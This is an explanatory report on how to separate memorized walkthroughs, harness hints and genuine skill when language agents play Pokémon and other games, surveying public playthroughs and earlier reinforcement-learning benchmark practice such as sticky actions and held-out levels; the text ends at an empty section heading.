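# Separating memorized walkthroughs and harness hints from skill in language agents that play games

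## Three sources of an agent's progress in a long game

A language agent is a language model run in a loop. It receives an observation of its environment, chooses an action, and repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out. Since early 2025, developers have tried such agents on long commercial video games, especially Pokémon. In this series of role-playing games, the player walks from town to town, catches and trains creatures, and wins eight badges from local champions called gym leaders. A person takes about 25 hours to finish one of these games. Several agents have now finished one in public runs, described in the next section.

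Such an agent may be able to find its way through a long and unfamiliar task, but its progress in the game doesn't establish that. The game was not really unfamiliar if the model's training data included dozens of guides to it, and the agent did little of the navigation and planning itself if the developer gave it a map, a route planner and a list of objectives.

### One turn of the game

The model itself only reads and writes. Everything else belongs to the harness (some writers say scaffold), the software around the model that determines what it sees, which tools it has, what it remembers and what instructions it gets. Qingze Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, published a very thin harness, about 800 lines of code, for Pokémon FireRed, a remake of one of the first games. A turn goes like this:

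1. The harness takes a screenshot from an emulator, a program that runs console games on an ordinary computer. It sends the model this picture, the model's own notes, and a fixed line asking what to do next.
2. The model reasons in text about what is on the screen, then calls a tool with a short list of buttons, for instance Up five times to walk along a path.
3. The harness presses the buttons, waits until the picture stops changing, and takes the next screenshot.
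4. When the model has found out something worth keeping, it rewrites its notes with a second tool. Early on, Hu's agent walked into a ledge, probed along it, found the gap, and noted that the character can cross ledges only downward.
5. After 20 turns the harness asks the model for a summary of where it is and what it was doing, deletes the history, pictures included, and puts the summary in its place. A model can take in only so much text and so many images at once (its context window), and a whole game would never fit.

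Hu's agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, needed 1,785 turns for the first badge.

More elaborate harnesses have the same basic structure. In Gemini Plays Pokémon, a livestream of Google's Gemini models, the harness lays a grid over each screenshot, adds data from the game's memory, and summarizes about every 100 actions, according to developer Joel Zhang's project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). The early version of Claude Plays Pokémon, a similar stream of Anthropic's models, had a "knowledge base" with separate sections for status, progress, objectives and inventory. A second model checked the knowledge base for mistakes after each summary, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a blog post that analyzes the system.

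### What the model learned, what it knew, what it got

In-context learning is improvement during use that comes from the model's own experience, held in its context or notes, without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). The note about ledges appears to be an example, since the agent hit an obstacle, wrote down a rule and followed it for the rest of the run. But guides to FireRed also explain ledges, so the model may have learned the rule in training.

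Pretraining exposure is the presence of a game's guides, wikis, transcripts or speedrun notes in the model's training data. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pokémon Red. Thirsty guards block the gates of Saffron City, and the player gets past them by buying a drink from a rooftop vending machine at a department store in another city. Nobody would deduce this, and human players find it by chance while exploring. OpenAI's GPT-5 could state it before playing. Researchers call such exposure contamination when it raises a test score without the ability the test was supposed to measure.

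Harness help, the remaining source, is whatever the developer's software or the developer in person contributes.

Besides these three sources, a model brings general skills to a game, such as reading, counting and recognizing a menu, which it also learned in training. Hu points out that a strict ban on prior knowledge would stop the model from recognizing that a box on the screen is a dialog box. General skills carry over to games that nobody has written about, unlike knowing which shop clerk has the parcel, so there is no reason to count them as contamination. The distinction is less clear for the conventions of a genre. It is also less clear if a company has trained its model on the game itself, which from outside would look much like heavy exposure to guides.

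### Kinds of harness help, and which of them are hints

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), a competition and benchmark for Pokémon agents, compares systems along five dimensions: the state the model receives, its tools, its memory, the feedback on its actions, and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it lies outside the harness. To identify where a correct move came from, it helps to make finer distinctions where advice enters, which gives six classes.

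*Perception.* Many harnesses read privileged state, meaning information from the game's memory that a human player would have to infer from the screen. The overlay in the early Claude harness gave the character's exact coordinates, money, badges, the health and moves of every creature on the team, and the walkable tiles. The Gemini harness kept a map that filled in as the agent explored and labeled each tile by type and number of visits. Hu reviewed nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots. The term "vision-only" should refer only to that setting, where the model has screenshots and its own notes but no privileged state or map. "Minimal" is a looser term. The minimalist harness in *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has no walkthrough, objective list or pathfinding, but it does include a text map of the visible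 area.

*Action.* In the Claude harness, the model named a spot on the screen, and the navigator tool computed the shortest path and pressed the buttons. The Gemini pathfinder was a second instance of the same model, instructed to simulate a search algorithm rather than run one, so at least the reasoning was still the model's.

*Memory* includes notes, summaries and knowledge bases. Hu's harness gives the model a blank page because a ready-made form would already reflect a decision about what matters in a Pokémon game.

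*Procedural advice* is guidance on how to work that doesn't describe what the game contains. Hu's instructions tell the model to try a different approach after a few failures and to treat its notes as guesses. Hu added the second rule after a smaller model wrote down that all movement failed, then relied on that note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns. Critics also belong in this class, such as the other instance of Gemini that reviewed the player's recent actions every 25 turns.

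*Game knowledge.* The expert harness that Karten, Zhang and colleagues used for comparison has a chart of which creature types beat which, a damage calculator and a curated list of objectives. In the PokéAgent competition, a team called Deepest wrote a "Guidebook" for its agent. In it, the team advised the agent to choose the water creature Mudkip because the first gym leader uses rock types, and included pictures of the buildings the agent had to find.

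*Human intervention during a run.* Zhang was still developing the harness during Gemini's first playthrough. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025), records that the agent was given the tool for boulder puzzles after it had solved two of the four puzzles in one cave and was making slow progress on the others.

From here on, "hint" means game-specific information or advice that the model gets from the developer and not from the game. Game knowledge is always a hint, but a blank notepad, a summary or a general warning against repetition is not. Privileged state is not a hint either, because it comes from the game, so a harness without hints can still do most of the model's perception for it.

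Each intervention has to be judged separately. Zhang wrote that the changes made during the first run were never specific hints, except for telling the model to talk to a certain enemy twice to get a key. But Julian Bradshaw (2025) reports in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* that Zhang also told the model directly to stay on one floor of a maze and solve it, though the model left the floor anyway. By the definition here, that instruction was also a hint. The boulder tool's prompt was a hint too, because it explained how the boulders behave.

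Tools can contain hints that aren't obvious. The label "cuttable" on a tree comes from the game's memory, but a person chose the word, and it reveals what to do with the tree. Deepest's pathfinder had the rule about one-way ledges built in, while Hu's agent had to discover it. Conversely, what looks like a hint from the harness can come from the model's pretraining. The critic in the Gemini harness supplied a "Walkthrough", but it wrote this from the model's own training data.

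### The errand for Oak's Parcel

Early in Pokémon Red and Blue, and in their remakes, the player chooses a first creature in Professor Oak's laboratory and walks north to Viridian City. A shop clerk there gives the player a parcel for the professor. The player takes it back to him and receives the Pokédex, an electronic encyclopedia of creatures. An old man blocks the road north out of Viridian City until the player has done this.

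An agent that has just arrived in the city may walk into the shop for any of three reasons. It may have tried the road, met the old man, found the way closed and started checking the buildings one by one. It may have skipped the road because the model's training data included Fandom's *Professor Oak* or Serebii's *Oak's Parcel*, fan reference pages that describe the errand in a few lines. Or the developer's list of objectives may include fetching the parcel. In all three cases, the emulator receives the same button presses and the count of milestones (fixed events, such as a badge or a delivery, that testers use to score progress) rises by the same amount.

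The source of an agent's progress can sometimes be identified from its written reasoning, but not from its score alone. In Hu's run, the model named the parcel 141 turns before the clerk produced it. A later section covers logs of this kind.

A low score doesn't rule out memorized knowledge of the game either. When Ashok and colleagues put an agent based on Gemini 3.6 Flash into Pokémon Red, it planned on the first frame to trigger Oak's appearance by trying to leave town. Within 100 steps it had collected the parcel and walked back to the laboratory. It knew the errand but never completed it, because its long-term memory failed and it kept trying to pick another first creature.

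So the sources don't simply add up, and knowing a game is not enough to play it. In response to the worry about contamination, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues argue that recalling facts about Pokémon differs from turning them into thousands of sound decisions. They found that frontier models without a harness completed practically nothing of the opening of Pokémon Emerald, which has many guides. Two months later, Karten, Zhang and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Pro, with their minimalist harness, typically reached 98 percent of 31 milestones in the same game. The two results alone can't show whether the gap came from the model, the text map or some other difference between the set-ups. This is the usual form of the attribution problem. A run yields one result for one combination of model, game and harness, so to credit any one of them, a tester has to change it and hold the others fixed.

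Exposure can even hurt an agent's progress. In the remakes of the first Pokémon games, the thirsty guards want tea, which does not exist in Pokémon Blue. Comanici and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro spending many hours in Blue looking for it.

### Why long commercial games make it worse

Players have published walkthroughs, wikis and speedruns covering Kanto, the region of the first Pokémon games and of FireRed, for decades. In April 2025, Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* noted that Claude already knew the names of the gym leaders and the order in which to beat them, though Anthropic had not trained it to play.

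The story also runs in a nearly fixed order. An old man in Viridian City stops any player without the Pokédex from going north, according to Glitch City's *Oak's Parcel prevented progress glitch*, which describes a bug that leaves players stranded there. Everyone who finishes the game without exploiting glitches has therefore run the Oak's Parcel errand at the same point in the story. As a result, a memorized list of steps works as a plan with hardly any adjustment. It also tends to match the testers' list of milestones, since both follow the plot. If the game shuffled its errands for each new player, the agent would at least have to look at the game to find out which errand came next.

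There were also few runs, because a single attempt took weeks in 2025. Luck affected the results considerably. Gemini once failed a difficult area because its bag was full and it could not accept the item it had come for. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models to test.

Cost is becoming a weaker excuse for doing so few runs. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run used $571 in tokens, so ten would cost under $6,000, though Portal is a much shorter puzzle game. The median cost of the Emerald runs with Gemini 3 Pro was between $110 and $215, depending on the harness. Hu, however, extrapolates that a full FireRed playthrough would take tens of thousands of turns and cost in the low thousands of dollars. Separating the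 three sources of progress requires several runs under each of several conditions, as in the test design near the end of the report, but most of the results that made headlines rest on one or two runs.

Separating these sources matters for predicting how an agent will do on other tasks. If many people have written about a task, it hardly matters whether the agent completes it from memory or by working it out, and a user may well prefer memory because it is quicker. But if nobody has documented the task, the model has no walkthrough to recall, and the developer can write hints only after somebody has solved it. The agent must then rely on general skill and whatever it learns on the way. A finished game of Pokémon is weak evidence about either until someone has measured how much the other sources contributed.

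## What the public Pokémon playthroughs reported

A public playthrough is a kind of case report: it can show that an outcome is possible, but seldom what produced it. These are the main runs so far:

| When | Game | Model | Harness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to May 2025 | Red | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Plays Pokémon | Stalled at three badges, after more than 200,000 actions |
| March 28 to May 2, 2025 | Blue | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | Gemini Plays Pokémon; the developer changed it during the run | Finished: 813 hours, about 106,500 actions |
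| From May 22, 2025 | Blue | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | Gemini Plays Pokémon, now fixed | Finished: 406.5 hours, 36,801 actions |
| 2025 | Red | GPT-5 | GPT Plays Pokémon, a separate stream | Finished: 6,470 steps |
| August 2025 | Yellow Legacy, hard mode | Gemini | Gemini Plays Pokémon; the model builds its own tools | Finished |
| Late 2025 | Crystal | GPT-5.1 | Fairly minimal | Finished: 108 hours, 9,454 steps |
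| Late 2025 | Crystal | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Plays Pokémon | Finished: about 424 hours |
| About March 2026 | Blue | Gemini | Gemini Plays Pokémon, much reduced | Finished |
| May 2026 | Red | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Plays Pokémon, revised | Finished |
| Announced June 2026 | FireRed | Claude Fable 5 | Vision-only, unpublished | Finished; no counts published |
| Reported September 2026 | Portal | GPT-6 Astra | No human help reported | Finished: 24 hours |

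The hours for Blue come from Google's *Gemini 2.5* report, and the action totals come from the stream. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* gives the GPT-5 figure, compared with 18,184 steps for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Yellow Legacy is a ROM hack, a fan-made modification of a commercial game. Karten, Zhang and colleagues give the date for Yellow Legacy and report that the Gemini agent also completed Crystal. In their abstract, they say it completed Crystal without losing a battle, but in the body of the paper they claim this only for the end of the game.

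### Claude on Red

David Hershey of Anthropic runs Claude Plays Pokémon. In April 2025, Bradshaw reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken about 215,000 actions in the public run. The agent had obtained Flash, a move that lights dark caves, after about 118,000 actions and had made almost no progress in the 500 hours since. Hershey relaunched the stream with Claude 4 in May, but the next few models got no further in the story.

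*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), a post that a friend of Bradshaw's mostly wrote and Bradshaw edited, describes the last stretch. Claude Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in Silph Co., an office tower, because it treated items on the ground as worthless and the key it needed was one of them. It spent another 112,000 steps in a mansion where it couldn't work out which switch moved which barrier. It then reached Victory Road, the cave before the final battles, where the player has to push boulders onto switches that Opus 4.5 couldn't see. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps and stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 got through and finished the game in May 2026.

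All these models had evidently been trained on text about the game. According to the post, they recalled the order of the plot and the rough location of dungeon exits and important items, but showed little or no knowledge of how to solve individual puzzles, which took up most of their steps. If this observation is right, memorized guides helped the agents get from one puzzle to the next but helped much less with solving them. However, the observation comes from watching the stream, and nobody measured the effect.

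The harness changed along with the model before the successful run. Hershey gave Opus 4.7 one tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for storing screenshots, and let it queue more button presses in one turn. Some older help had been removed by then, including the critic, some hints about what things on the screen looked like, and general advice in the prompt. The zoom tool seems to have been added because of the invisible switches, though Opus 4.7 could see them without it. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to throw away, early on, the item that teaches Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave and resets its puzzles. Earlier Claude models had undone their own progress by using it. Running Opus 4.6 in the revised harness would help separate these explanations, but the post's writers did not know how an older model would do in it.

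### Gemini on Blue

Joel Zhang developed the harness publicly during the first Gemini run. Bradshaw noticed that even the screenshot labels changed from week to week. On April 14, 17 days into the run, Gemini received the pathfinder and used it to solve a maze in the Rocket Hideout. It received the tool for boulder puzzles in Victory Road, close to the end. The 813 hours therefore include play under several harnesses, which Zhang adjusted as difficulties arose. According to the *Gemini 2.5* report, Gemini wrote most of the prompts for the two tools, so not all of this help came from a human, but Zhang decided when the agent needed it.

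On the project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang denies having given Gemini specific hints, including walkthroughs or direct instructions for areas like Mt. Moon, a cave early in the game. Zhang admits one exception, in the Rocket Hideout, where a gang member called a Rocket Grunt has the Lift Key, which unlocks the elevator to the gang's leader. Zhang told Gemini that the player has to beat the grunt and then talk to the grunt again to get the key. Zhang justifies this by saying that the need to talk twice was a bug, which the makers fixed in Pokémon Yellow. That seems a fair reason for giving the hint, but it doesn't make the hint less valuable, because Gemini could not reach the gang's leader without the key, and nobody knows how long it would have taken to try the second conversation unprompted.

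Zhang considered supplying an outside walkthrough but ruled it out as unfair. However, the critic kept writing its own "Walkthrough", so the harness excluded published guides but regularly prompted for whatever the model remembered of them.

The run that began on May 22 is the cleaner case. Zhang committed to intervening only if a limitation of the system left the agent stuck, perhaps for weeks, and to restarting the run after fixing the problem. The agent finished in half the time of the first run. The finished harness may not be the only reason, because the model was also newer and the prompt now told it to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about events and item locations. According to the *Gemini 2.5* report, this instruction seems to have prevented some errors carried over from other Pokémon games, but may also have deprived the agent of useful knowledge in a few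 critical places. Luck may have contributed too, since the agent needed 5 attempts at the Safari Zone, a park with a step limit, compared with 17 in the first run. However, it also went through the Seafoam Islands, a difficult optional dungeon that the first run had bypassed.

One episode in the Gemini runs is hard to attribute to memorization. On Cycling Road, a slope constantly pushes the player south. Because the harness spaced out its button presses, two squares on that road became traps that don't exist for someone playing on a Game Boy. Gemini landed on one and spent four hours trying to escape by walking, using an item called Escape Rope and using Dig, before using Fly, a move that carries the player to any town already visited. The *Gemini 2.5* report argues that no guide could have contained this solution, since the situation can't arise in the ordinary game. That's a good argument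 that the situation was new, but every guide explains what Fly does, so the agent was probably applying a remembered fact to a problem nobody had written about.

### What the two harnesses gave the model

Most of the early commentary set Gemini's progress against Claude's. In spring 2025 the two agents were working with quite different help:

| | Claude Plays Pokémon | Gemini Plays Pokémon |
|---|---|---|
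| Screenshot | Coordinates and walkable squares drawn over it | Grid and more detailed text labels drawn over it |
| Data from game memory | Position, money, badges, state of the team | Position, state of the team, map details, type of each square |
| Map beyond the screen | None reported | Text map that fills in as the agent explores, with exits marked |
| Movement | Tool that walks to any reachable point on the screen | Manual, or a second Gemini that plans a route across explored squares |
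| Puzzles | No special tool reported | Second Gemini for boulder puzzles, added late in the first run |
| Memory | Knowledge base that the model edits, plus summaries | Summaries about every 100 turns, compressed again every 1,000, plus a list of goals |
| Critic | Second Claude that checks the knowledge base | Second Gemini that reviews play and suggests what to do next |
| Development | Mostly before the stream began | During the first run |

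Bradshaw thought Gemini's labels and map gave it a significant advantage, because neither model could read the screen well. He thought Claude's movement tool was arguably better than Gemini's, but a commenter on the post disagreed. Claude could only name a destination already on the screen, so the main model still had to work out how to get around a long wall, while Gemini's pathfinder could cross half a map in one go. The commenter's point seems stronger for places the agent has already explored. The pathfinder could not enter unexplored squares, so it was no use in new territory.

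Gemini got much of its information about what was on screen from the map and labels. At one point Zhang removed the images, and the agent played about as well from the text alone. To that extent, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished a text version of Pokémon Blue that the harness produced from the game's memory.

### Hours, actions and steps

The main results for these runs are in units that can't be converted into one another. Between the two runs on Pokémon Blue, the number of hours fell by half and the number of actions fell by about 65 percent, so the size of the improvement depends on the unit.

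The number of hours a playthrough takes depends on server availability as well as the model's play. In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Zhang describes a race between the two models. Gemini 3 Pro was often overloaded and had long spans of downtime, according to a passage quoted in the Hacker News thread on the post. Its 424 hours therefore overstate how long it played, which makes the comparison with GPT-5.1's 108 hours unfair by an unknown amount. The two models also used different harnesses. The *Gemini 2.5* report uses hours because they account for how long a model spends on each action. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash needed more actions to reach its goals but made each one much faster, and a count of actions alone would ignore that speed.

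An action or step is normally one turn of the agent's loop, and a turn can contain one button press or a long series. TechRadar took GPT-5's 6,470 steps to be steps walked by the game's hero, and its headline called them a "time". Hershey let Opus 4.7 queue more presses, which by itself lowered its step count. One viewer of the stream suspected that Opus 4.7 had pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. The Gemini stream's counter was also off for roughly the first 48 hours, and when Bradshaw wrote, nobody knew how many actions it had missed, so its count of 106,500 is probably a little low.

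Karten, Zhang and colleagues count button presses in their experiments, a measure that means the same thing in every harness. But it leaves out the model's thinking, which accounts for most of a run's cost. A reader in the Hacker News thread estimated that the Gemini 3 Pro run cost $22,560 by multiplying its 1.88 billion tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) by the output price. This is almost certainly too high, since input tokens are cheaper and agents process far more input than output.

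### Why the runs can't rank models

Converting all progress into button presses would still not give a reliable ranking of the models, because each stream ran one company's models in one developer's harness, mostly once per model. Asked why Gemini had done so much better than Claude, Zhang answered "Better framework, in my opinion", and the project page includes a request not to treat the stream as a benchmark. Logan Kilpatrick of Google included a caveat about the different harness when he publicized Gemini's lead. Chance also matters with so few runs. The time Claude took to leave Mt. Moon varied widely between attempts, depending on where it happened to wander.

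*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes much of Gemini's early lead to remembering one fact about the game, that the way out of Cerulean City is past a tree on the east side that the player can cut down. That may be right, but the Gemini harness could also explain the success, because it labeled such trees "cuttable", at least in its final form.

Comparisons within one harness are better evidence. In the *Gemini 2.5* report, several Gemini models played Blue with the same harness and the same starter Pokémon, and 2.5 Flash often failed to find even simple paths that 2.5 Pro found. Zhang's race on Crystal also compared models within one harness. These results support a claim about which Gemini model plays better with Zhang's tools, but there are too few runs to estimate by how much.

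A single finished run shows that a particular model with a particular harness can complete the game. Later runs have had less and less help. In about March 2026, Gemini finished Blue without the map, the ready-made pathfinder and boulder tools, or the data on which squares it could walk on, though it could still write its own pathfinding programs. Completion no longer requires the help that Gemini 2.5 Pro had, but it doesn't show whether the agents replaced that help with better vision and reasoning or with better recall of Kanto.

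### Claude Fable 5 on FireRed, and GPT-6 on Portal

Anthropic made the boldest and least documented claim of this kind when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It said that earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools, "but Fable 5 beat FireRed with a minimal, vision-only harness." The caption of an accompanying time-lapse video describes a playthrough from start to finish using only raw screenshots, with "no maps, navigation aids, or extra game-state information."

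Anthropic did not publish the harness code or the prompt, and did not define "minimal". The announcement omits the cost and the number of steps, tokens, hours and attempts, so a reader can't tell how many attempts preceded the one in the video. Hu, whose independent run covered the first of the eight badges, points out that the announcement also doesn't state how many tools the model had or whether the game paused while the model was thinking.

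The wording rules out privileged state, which every earlier Claude run on the public stream had, but it doesn't rule out hints. A page of advice about gym leaders in the prompt, for example, would not be a map, a navigation aid or game-state information. There is no reason to think Anthropic used such a prompt, but the published description would fit a run with one. The announcement's claim is about how little the harness supplied, and it doesn't cover what Fable 5 already knew about FireRed.

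Public playthroughs also include Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. Benchmark.pl's *GPT 6 nauczyło się grać w Portala* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra played it from beginning to end without human help, watching the screen, planning its moves and solving the puzzles. One completed run can't show that the model learned anything while playing, although the Polish headline translates as "GPT 6 has learned to play Portal". Portal came out in 2007, and players have published solutions to all its test chambers.

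## How reinforcement-learning benchmarks dealt with memorized play

Reinforcement-learning researchers, who train agents by trial and error to maximize a reward, faced a similar problem with Atari games about ten years earlier. Their agents had never read a walkthrough, but they could get a high score by memorizing one successful run, and researchers couldn't tell from the score alone whether an agent had done this or learned to play.

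Most of this work used the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform that runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console in an emulator.

### Replaying one good run

Neither the Atari 2600 console nor its emulator had a source of random numbers. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain that almost every game began in the same state and always responded to the same button presses in the same way. An agent could therefore ignore the screen and play back a fixed list of presses, which is called open-loop control. In closed-loop control, the agent chooses each action based on what it has just observed.

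Some of the same researchers had written an algorithm called the Brute to exploit this:

1. The Brute stores the games it has played as a tree, in which each node stands for one complete history of actions and observations.
2. At each node it records the reward and the next node for every action it has tried. One try is enough, because the outcome will never differ.
3. It works backward from the ends of the branches to compute the best total it knows how to reach from each node.
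4. In the next game it follows the best branch so far, with an occasional random press in case that leads somewhere better.

The Brute can't apply what it learns from one history to another, so if it reaches two nearly identical screens by different routes, it has to start from scratch on the second. Yet in an earlier experiment that Machado and colleagues cite, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In their own comparison on five games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN (Deep Q-Networks, DeepMind's neural-network agent) in Asterix and Space Invaders, but did worse in the other three. In Freeway, it averaged 1.1 points and DQN averaged 32.2. Memorizing did not work well in every game, but it worked in enough of them to make a high score poor evidence of learning.

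### Different starting points

An early remedy was to begin each test game with a random number of "no-ops", steps in which the agent does nothing, usually up to 30. This shifts the timing of later events, so a single memorized sequence no longer works. But the game is still deterministic after the wait, and a limit of 30 no-ops allows only 31 possible openings, so an agent could memorize a sequence for each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well under this rule, and that the wait has no effect in Freeway.

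Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a harder test. For each game, they took 100 starting points from a human professional's play, ran the agent from each one, and counted only the points the agent scored from there. DQN did much worse than it had with no-op starts. On a scale where a random player gets 0 and the professional gets 100, its score fell from 43 to 7 in Alien and from 54 to 4 in Zaxxon, but only from 1,327 to 1,149 in Breakout. Nair and colleagues left DQN off their chart for six of the 49 games because it had scored less than a random player.

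Not all of this drop is evidence of memorized sequences. DQN chooses its actions based on the screen, so it wasn't replaying a memorized sequence. More likely, it had learned to handle only the positions its own play led to. The two tests also had different time limits, 5 and 30 minutes. Machado and colleagues add that starting points are hard to choose without bias and that they change the available score. For example, an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can't win the full 21 points. The game after each human start is also as deterministic as before, so this test doesn't rule out the Brute either.

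### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues wanted randomness that lasted for the whole game and hurt only agents that depended on exact repetition, so they used sticky actions. At every time step, with probability 0.25, the environment ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. A memorized sequence plays out exactly only if every change of action takes effect on time. For 20 changes, the probability of that is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent.

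They trained and tested the Brute and DQN with and without sticky actions, and got these average scores:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

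The Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN lost at most 11 percent and a simpler learning method lost between 1 and 19 percent.

Other kinds of noise would also have stopped the Brute, but they would have hurt good players more. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by hopping over the edge. If the environment sometimes substituted a random action, even a perfect player would fall off. With sticky actions, a careful player can release the joystick before reaching the edge, and the previous hop will probably not repeat for long enough to matter.

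Machado and colleagues also proposed rules for reporting results. Researchers should:

- tune their settings on one group of games and test on others;
- measure training in frames and not in games played, because better agents play longer games;
- end a game only when it is over, and not whenever the agent loses a life;
- report the average of the last games played during training, at several fixed points (the paper used the last 100 games before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames).

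The last rule replaced the common practice of picking the agent's best version from all of training. The best of many noisy scores overestimates how good the agent is and hides any later collapse in performance.

### The dispute over Go-Explore

In November 2018, Uber AI Labs announced that it had solved Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which ordinary agents usually failed to leave the first room. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, reported an average score of 469,209, compared with the previous record of 11,347.

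Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the button presses that led to them. It picks a situation, restores the emulator to that state, presses random buttons from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. Once this search finds a high-scoring route, a second phase trains a neural network to imitate it. The network takes only the screen as input, and its training includes random no-ops (steps with no button pressed) so that it can cope with small differences in timing.

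Critics objected to the search phase. In The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest* (2018), Julian Togelius, who applies AI to games, said that Go-Explore "throws the whole RL problem overboard" and just searches, exploiting a deterministic, resettable simulation. Others asked why Uber had tested with no-ops when sticky actions were available.

Lehman and colleagues replied within about a week that randomness in testing and randomness in training were separate questions. They agreed that the test should include randomness because the finished player should cope with it, but they saw no reason to require it in training when a simulator was available. Someone who needs a robot to find survivors after a disaster doesn't care whether it first practiced in a deterministic simulation. They accepted that an agent learning directly in the real world can't practice this way,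 and suggested a benchmark for each case.

The Go-Explore team also tested the networks with sticky actions, and the average score in Montezuma's Revenge fell from 469,209 to 72,543. (Their post attributes the 72,543 figure to a weaker version of Go-Explore, apparently by mistake.) When they added sticky actions to the imitation phase as well, the average rose to 281,264. In Pitfall, it fell from over 21,000 to 4,655, then rose to 20,527. The original networks had evidently relied on precise timing much more than the no-op test showed, but the routes still worked once a network had learned to follow them under noise.

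The dispute ended with most of the critics' standard adopted. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) tested their final networks with sticky actions in *First return, then explore* and added a version of Go-Explore that can handle randomness throughout training. They also did not count some other algorithms' points in Pitfall because those algorithms had played without sticky actions.

### Levels kept back for the test

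With sticky actions, agents still trained and tested on the same game. In most of machine learning this would be a basic error, since a model can do well on examples it has seen and fail on new ones. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI therefore built CoinRun, a platform game described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make as many levels as they want and reserve some for testing.

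Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels. The generalization gap is the success rate on the training levels minus the rate on the new ones. With few training levels, agents did very well on those levels and much worse on new ones. The gap narrowed with more training levels, but it was still substantial below about 4,000 and had not quite closed at 16,000.

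Cobbe and colleagues' next benchmark, Procgen, extended this to 16 games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that in some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones. One experiment gave agents the same levels in the same order every time, as many Atari games do. The agents got steadily further in training, which looked like progress, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about how to play a new one.

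### From single scores to intervals

A separate problem was that researchers trained each agent only a few times, often three or five, because training was expensive. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues trained several published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They found that summary scores based on only a few runs varied enough to cast doubt on many published comparisons.

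"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommended the interquartile mean, which is calculated by putting the scores from all runs and all games on a common scale, sorting them, dropping the highest and lowest quarters, and averaging the rest. An ordinary mean can depend heavily on one or two games with very high scores, while a median can stay the same even if an agent scores zero in nearly half of the games.

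They used a bootstrap to express the uncertainty. For each game, a computer randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then recomputes the interquartile mean and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results.

### Current practice on Atari

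Sticky actions became the default in *Dopamine* (2018), a widely used research framework. In Dopamine, they usually lowered the scores of both DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead. Sticky actions are still common. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) uses them on 57 games with three runs per game, which is few runs by the standards of Agarwal and colleagues. Some researchers also avoid tuning an agent to each game. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) uses the same agent settings for all ten difficult games in its tests.

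Researchers don't follow the whole protocol consistently, though. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), most work with sticky actions still gives the agent only the buttons that do something in that game, which makes the problem easier, and many papers still report the best version of the agent. Some new work doesn't use sticky actions. For example, *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) tests models that predict the next frame of a game and keeps the settings those models trained with.

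In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) used the same platform to test nine language models on 20 Atari games, with ten 30-second runs per game. They turned sticky actions off to remove randomness. That is less worrying than it would be for the Brute, because a language model is unlikely to have memorized button presses to the nearest tenth of a second. But without sticky actions, the ten runs probably differ mainly in what the model happened to write. Agents trained on the individual games came first in 14 of the 16 games where Fu and colleagues could include them, so whatever the language models had read about Atari did not make up for their lack of practice.

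### HackAtari

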